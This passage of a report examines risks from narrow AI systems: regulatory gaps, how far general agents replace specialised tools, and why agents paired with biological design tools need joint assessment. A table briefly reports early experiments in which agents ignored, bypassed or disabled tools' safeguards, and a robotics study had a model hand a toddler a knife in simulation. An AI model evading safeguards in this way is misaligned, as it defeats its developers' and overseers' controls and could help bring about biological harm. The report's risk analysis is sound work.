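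So the experts considered dangerous strengths a bigger threat than incompetence, but they did not dismiss incompetence. A risk of at least 5 per cent in five years would be alarming in other industries. The last row of the table is also evidence against the claim of neglect, because slightly more participants claimed to know about unreliable systems than about dangerous ones.

The percentages need caution. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other criteria. The financial test is much easier to meet than Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 2024 CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion, so a failure some 20 times as expensive would qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give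 higher probabilities of disaster than people with good forecasting records, and that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys.

The study also had no separate questions about narrow and general systems, but some participants had narrow ones in mind. One expected many narrow programs over the next five years, each pursuing a goal such as managing a power grid, and thought they would do more limited damage than a single superintelligence. Another thought specialised biology models would pose "massive" dangers if they advanced. A third listed casualties from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, and a fourth blamed the Boeing crashes on a lack of transparency. The harm from narrow systems is therefore spread over several of the 24 categories, and the study gives no total for it.

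### Regulators who already assess narrow systems

The best argument that risk assessment doesn't neglect narrow systems is that regulators have overseen many of them for decades. These regulators may never use the phrase "AI risk", but they are often stricter than anyone who oversees chatbots.

In aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once in 20 years. Developers of frontier models do not have to show that their systems meet any comparable standard.

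In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use narrow AI, most of them for reading medical images. In finance, European trading firms must test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once. US stockbrokers must have controls that block mistaken orders.

Such rules can fail, as two of the accidents described earlier show. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and the software faced a lower standard than it should have. The American rule on stockbrokers' controls dates from 2010, two years before Knight Capital's loss, and Knight was the first firm the SEC punished for breaking it. A regulator was already responsible for each system, and the problem was a poor assessment at Boeing and a broken rule at Knight.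 More attention from AI safety researchers would not obviously have helped.

Regulation is much looser for some other narrow systems. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve driving software before it goes on the road. Companies must report certain crashes, and states can restrict or withdraw permits. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo kept its permits when California barred its cars from freeways in 2026. This approach catches faults that appear gradually, but it would do little about a faulty update that reached every car on the same night.

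The reply is weakest for weapons, because the buyer usually does the assessment. An international treaty requires its members to check whether new weapons would be lawful, but few countries are known to do this systematically. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These reviews cover one weapon at a time and are not designed to find out whether mass production of a lawful drone could lead to a catastrophe, or whether two countries' warning systems might start a war by reacting to each other.

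The same limitation affects civilian regulators. An aviation authority examines aircraft and a financial authority examines trading firms, but the faulty CrowdStrike update hit airlines, banks and hospitals at the same time. Each regulator could do its job well and still miss a weakness that all their industries shared.

### Where a gap remains

Putting these bodies side by side shows which narrow systems nobody has a clear duty to assess.

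| System | Who has to assess it before use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner control software | Manufacturer and aviation regulator | Wrong assumptions about pilots |
| Trading program | The firm, under financial rules | Reactions between different firms' programs |
| Driving software | Mostly the manufacturer | Faults that affect a whole fleet |
| Missile or drone guidance | The armed forces that buy it | Secrecy, and reviews of one weapon at a time |
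| Small open chatbot | Usually only the developer, if anyone | Too little computation for the strictest rules |
| Open biological design tool | Nobody, in most cases | No regulator and no control over users |

The last row shows the clearest gap. An open biological design tool is too specialised for most rules on general-purpose AI. It isn't a medical device, because no doctor uses it to treat a patient, and the European exemption for research may also apply. Laboratory safety committees mainly oversee experiments, not models posted online for others to use. Yet, unlike a program for reading X-rays, such a tool could contribute to a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

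Most narrow systems lack at least one of the features that create this gap. Trading programs could do enormous damage but have a regulator, while chess programs have no regulator and do not need one. Software that recognises people in pictures comes closer to having all the features, because it is freely available and somebody could fit it to an armed drone. Joseph Redmon, who created a popular open program of this kind called YOLO, gave up computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. But a swarm of armed drones large enough to cause a global catastrophe would also need factories, which governments can find and close.

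Assessing a malicious worm, or self-spreading program, in advance is unrealistic because nobody would submit one for approval. Security agencies can still assess the computers it might infect, which is where most of the protection has to come from.

Researchers already assess the risks of biological tools, and the Global Risk Index has rated 13 of them as needing action. But no authority has both the duty to read such a finding and the power to delay a release because of it, and attention from more researchers would not create one.

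A new threshold based on computation would be simple to apply and would catch the largest biological models, but it would miss small ones with dangerous abilities. Testing every tool for dangerous abilities would be more accurate but would need far more experts. Public research funders might be able to combine the two, since many developers depend on their grants. They could ask a few questions about every proposed tool, demand a full assessment only for those that deal with human pathogens or large genomes, and make publication of the model depend on the results. These rules would not bind private companies, or laboratories in countries whose funders did not take part.

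## Whether general-purpose agents make the question obsolete

Gaps in the rules for narrow AI would matter less if narrow AI were about to disappear. General-purpose models now do much of the work that once needed specialised software, and in 2023 some people already expected the weak stage of AI to be brief. On this view, one general model will soon replace the narrow systems that design proteins, steer robots and find software flaws, so testing a few dozen leading models will cover nearly all of the danger.

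There is strong evidence that general models are catching up with specialized ones. It is much less clear that testing the general models would cover the danger from specialized ones, partly because people can keep using a downloaded protein-design tool after something better is available.

### Chatbots in robot bodies

Robotics is a hard case for general models because controlling a body seems to have little in common with writing text. Specialised robot models usually learn from demonstrations of each task and often perform poorly when the surroundings change. In January 2026, Tsui, Fang and Hwu, in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, tried controlling robots with an unmodified AI agent built for software engineering.

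General models have quickly become better at operating robots. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not carry out a set of tasks with a robot dog by itself, and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything the human teams in the experiment had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The team members were not robotics experts, so the result does not compare the model with the best humans.

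Two-legged robots are harder to control. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported that none of their models could get a simulated humanoid up from the floor even once. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) described a test in which language models controlled the same type of humanoid by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in rooms it had not seen. Each model made 100 scored attempts in total.

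| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score, with credit for partial success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The two tests set different tasks, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but a 61 per cent success rate is remarkable for a model that also writes essays. Performance varied widely by task. Forty of Astra's 61 successes came from four tasks it completed every time: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart, and walking to a goal, which every model always managed. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes in a dishwasher rack.

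Language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed only for robots, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which evaluates robot software. Playground doubts that general intelligence fully explains this lead. Models that program better usually control robots better too, but the odds of one model, Astra, beating a rival are about nine times what its programming scores would predict. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, general models are overtaking specialist systems partly because they get the same kind of specialised training.

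### Where specialists are still in use

Weather forecasting is one field where a specialised model is among the best tools available. Google DeepMind's weather model predicts hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. An official at the US National Hurricane Center named it among the best aids for predicting a storm's path and strength, according to the AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). The model also makes everyday forecasts, but it is still specialised for weather.

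In October 2026, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A single storm is weak evidence, but the improvement in three-day forecasts is an average over many storms. Because these comparisons were with older weather models, they do not show how well a chatbot would forecast hurricanes, but they do show that specialised AI is still entering important public services.

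The hurricane center also has a sensible defence against the model's mistakes. Its forecasters compare several models, because any one model's prediction can change wildly from one run to the next. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites, which the model does not use. If they relied on one model, an error could lead officials to evacuate the wrong stretch of coast.

Specialist systems are also faster. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's balance in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could give only 0.2 to 0.4. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover 75 to 150 metres between commands. The researchers had to pause the simulation while each model computed its next command. Faster chips will help, but missiles and trading programs need fast responses now.

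General models are also expensive to run. In one set of real-robot tests, Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. If progress continued at the pace of the previous three months, the best model would finish nine in ten within a year, for about $12 each. At the pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is too short a period for a reliable forecast, so specialized systems could keep their cost advantage for one year or for many.

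A narrow system is also often easier to certify. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A general model with 100 different jobs needs that many tests for each job, or about 300,000 in total. A hospital that used the general model for only one job would need only 3,000, but it would also have to make sure that nobody could use the model for the other 99.

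There is a theoretical reason to expect that general-purpose agents won't make every specialised system obsolete. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an idealised learner that does better on average across all possible tasks than any other system. Even this learner may lose to a specialised system on a fixed set of tests, although it will eventually win as the set gets broader. Many disasters depend on a small number of difficult tasks, such as predicting how a mutation affects a virus. A specialised system could stay ahead on those tasks after general models had overtaken it elsewhere, though the theory doesn't show that it will.

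### General models that make narrow ones

General models can also create new narrow systems. A language model too slow to keep a robot upright can write a small program to do it, and that program then runs by itself at full speed. Several of the models Berman and colleagues tested wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. Given four hours and a graphics chip, some models also trained small neural networks to control robots.

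The Frontier Model Forum warns of a similar possibility in biology, where people without expertise might use agents to build or adapt biological tools for narrow purposes. If that becomes easy, general models could increase the number of specialised tools, and many of the new ones would never appear in a published list.

### When an agent operates a biological tool

The most worrying combination would be a general-purpose agent operating a specialised biological tool. The Forum examined this in a July 2026 issue brief. An agent here is a leading general model that can plan, remember, use other software and carry out many steps without supervision.

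Many biological tools are hard to use. A user may have to choose the right one, type commands, prepare data in an exact format, write scripts to connect several tools and interpret technical results. An agent can do much of this. The tool supplies the specialised predictions and designs, so the agent doesn't need to be better than the tool at biology.

The Forum says the combination could increase the danger in two ways. It could let beginners use tools that previously required years of training. It could also increase the greatest possible harm by helping experts combine several tools and improve a design over many rounds. An agent that operates design tools could therefore give beginners some of the advantage that experts already get from them.

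Agents may also make it harder to keep dangerous tools out of reach. The Forum thinks agents could help someone build an imitation of a private tool from published papers and open software, or restore knowledge that developers deliberately left out of a model.

The brief is based on earlier research and conversations with experts, and the Forum did no experiments of its own. The evidence is much better for some of these concerns than for others.

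| Concern | Evidence in the brief |
|---|---|
| Agents can choose and operate biological tools | Early tests found that they can do basic versions of both |
| Agents can get around safeguards built into a tool | Early experiments suggest that they may ignore, bypass or disable them |
| AI-altered DNA orders can escape suppliers' checks | Improved software catches some altered or divided sequences |
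| Agents can run a whole project, including experiments | None; the Forum expects this may be possible in the near future |
| Agents and tools together can produce a worse pathogen than experts could | None; the Forum relies on expert judgement |

Therefore, nobody has shown that combining an agent with a biological tool makes a catastrophe more likely. Even if the two produced an excellent design, somebody would still have to make it, and most beginners in the laboratory trial failed at that stage. The Forum points out that automated laboratories that accept orders over the internet could make this stage easier too.

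### Why separate tests can miss the danger

Suppose a project needs a working protein design. A beginner has a tool that designs proteins well but is hard to operate, an agent that operates software well but designs proteins badly, or both. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the beginner has | Chance of operating the tool correctly | Chance that the design works | Chance of success |
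|---|---|---|---|
| The tool only | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| The agent only | No tool to operate | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 80% | 30% | 24% |

If a regulator set a limit of 5 per cent, the tool and the agent would each pass when tested separately, but the combination would far exceed the limit. If the laboratory work succeeds only one time in 20, the beginner's overall chance of success with the tool is 0.075 per cent without the agent and 16 times as high, 1.2 per cent, with it, though the project is still likely to fail.

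Robotics offers evidence that tests of a general model can miss dangers that appear when it controls something else. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were only described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in them, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One model, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates would not apply to ordinary use.

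Combining two systems can also make them less capable. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a specialised program that controlled a robot arm. On tasks the program could already do, the pair did worse than the program alone, and the program lost most of its performance under older language models. On tasks the program could not do by itself, the strongest language models helped. An assessor who added up the two systems' strengths would have been wrong about both kinds of task.

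### What a joint assessment would test

The most direct method would be an experiment with four groups of beginners, who would all attempt the same harmless substitute for a dangerous task. One group would have the tool, another the agent, another both and another neither. The researchers could then calculate how much of the effect came from the combination itself:

Joint effect = success with both − success with the tool − success with the agent + success with neither

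If the group with neither system has no chance of success, the invented numbers above give a joint effect of 24 − 1.5 − 1 + 0, or 21.5 percentage points. A negative joint effect would mean that the two systems interfered with each other, or that either one was enough on its own. Researchers should repeat the experiment with experts, since they are the people the combination might help to do something entirely new.

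Drawing on the Forum's recommendations, a joint assessment would also examine whether:

- the agent can choose suitable tools, connect them and improve a design over several rounds
- it can rebuild a restricted tool from published information, or restore an ability that developers removed
- the tool's safeguards still work when an agent operates it
- monitoring software can recognise misuse that is spread over many small steps, each of which looks harmless.

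Testing every combination would be impractical. Pairing ten agents with the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red would give 130 combinations, and letting each agent use two of the tools together would add 780. The results would also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, nine of the ten best systems in Playground's robot index were less than three months old. If agents for biology improve at a similar rate, a tool that was fairly safe in January could be dangerous by December, even if nobody changed it.

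It is also unclear who should do the testing. AI companies can watch how their own agents use biological tools, but the Forum says they cannot monitor all the tools that other people build. Tool developers may not know which agents people connect to their tools. Someone who runs an open general model and a downloaded tool on a private computer could avoid both kinds of monitoring. That person would still need DNA, which is one reason the Forum supports screening DNA orders as well as placing controls on the software.
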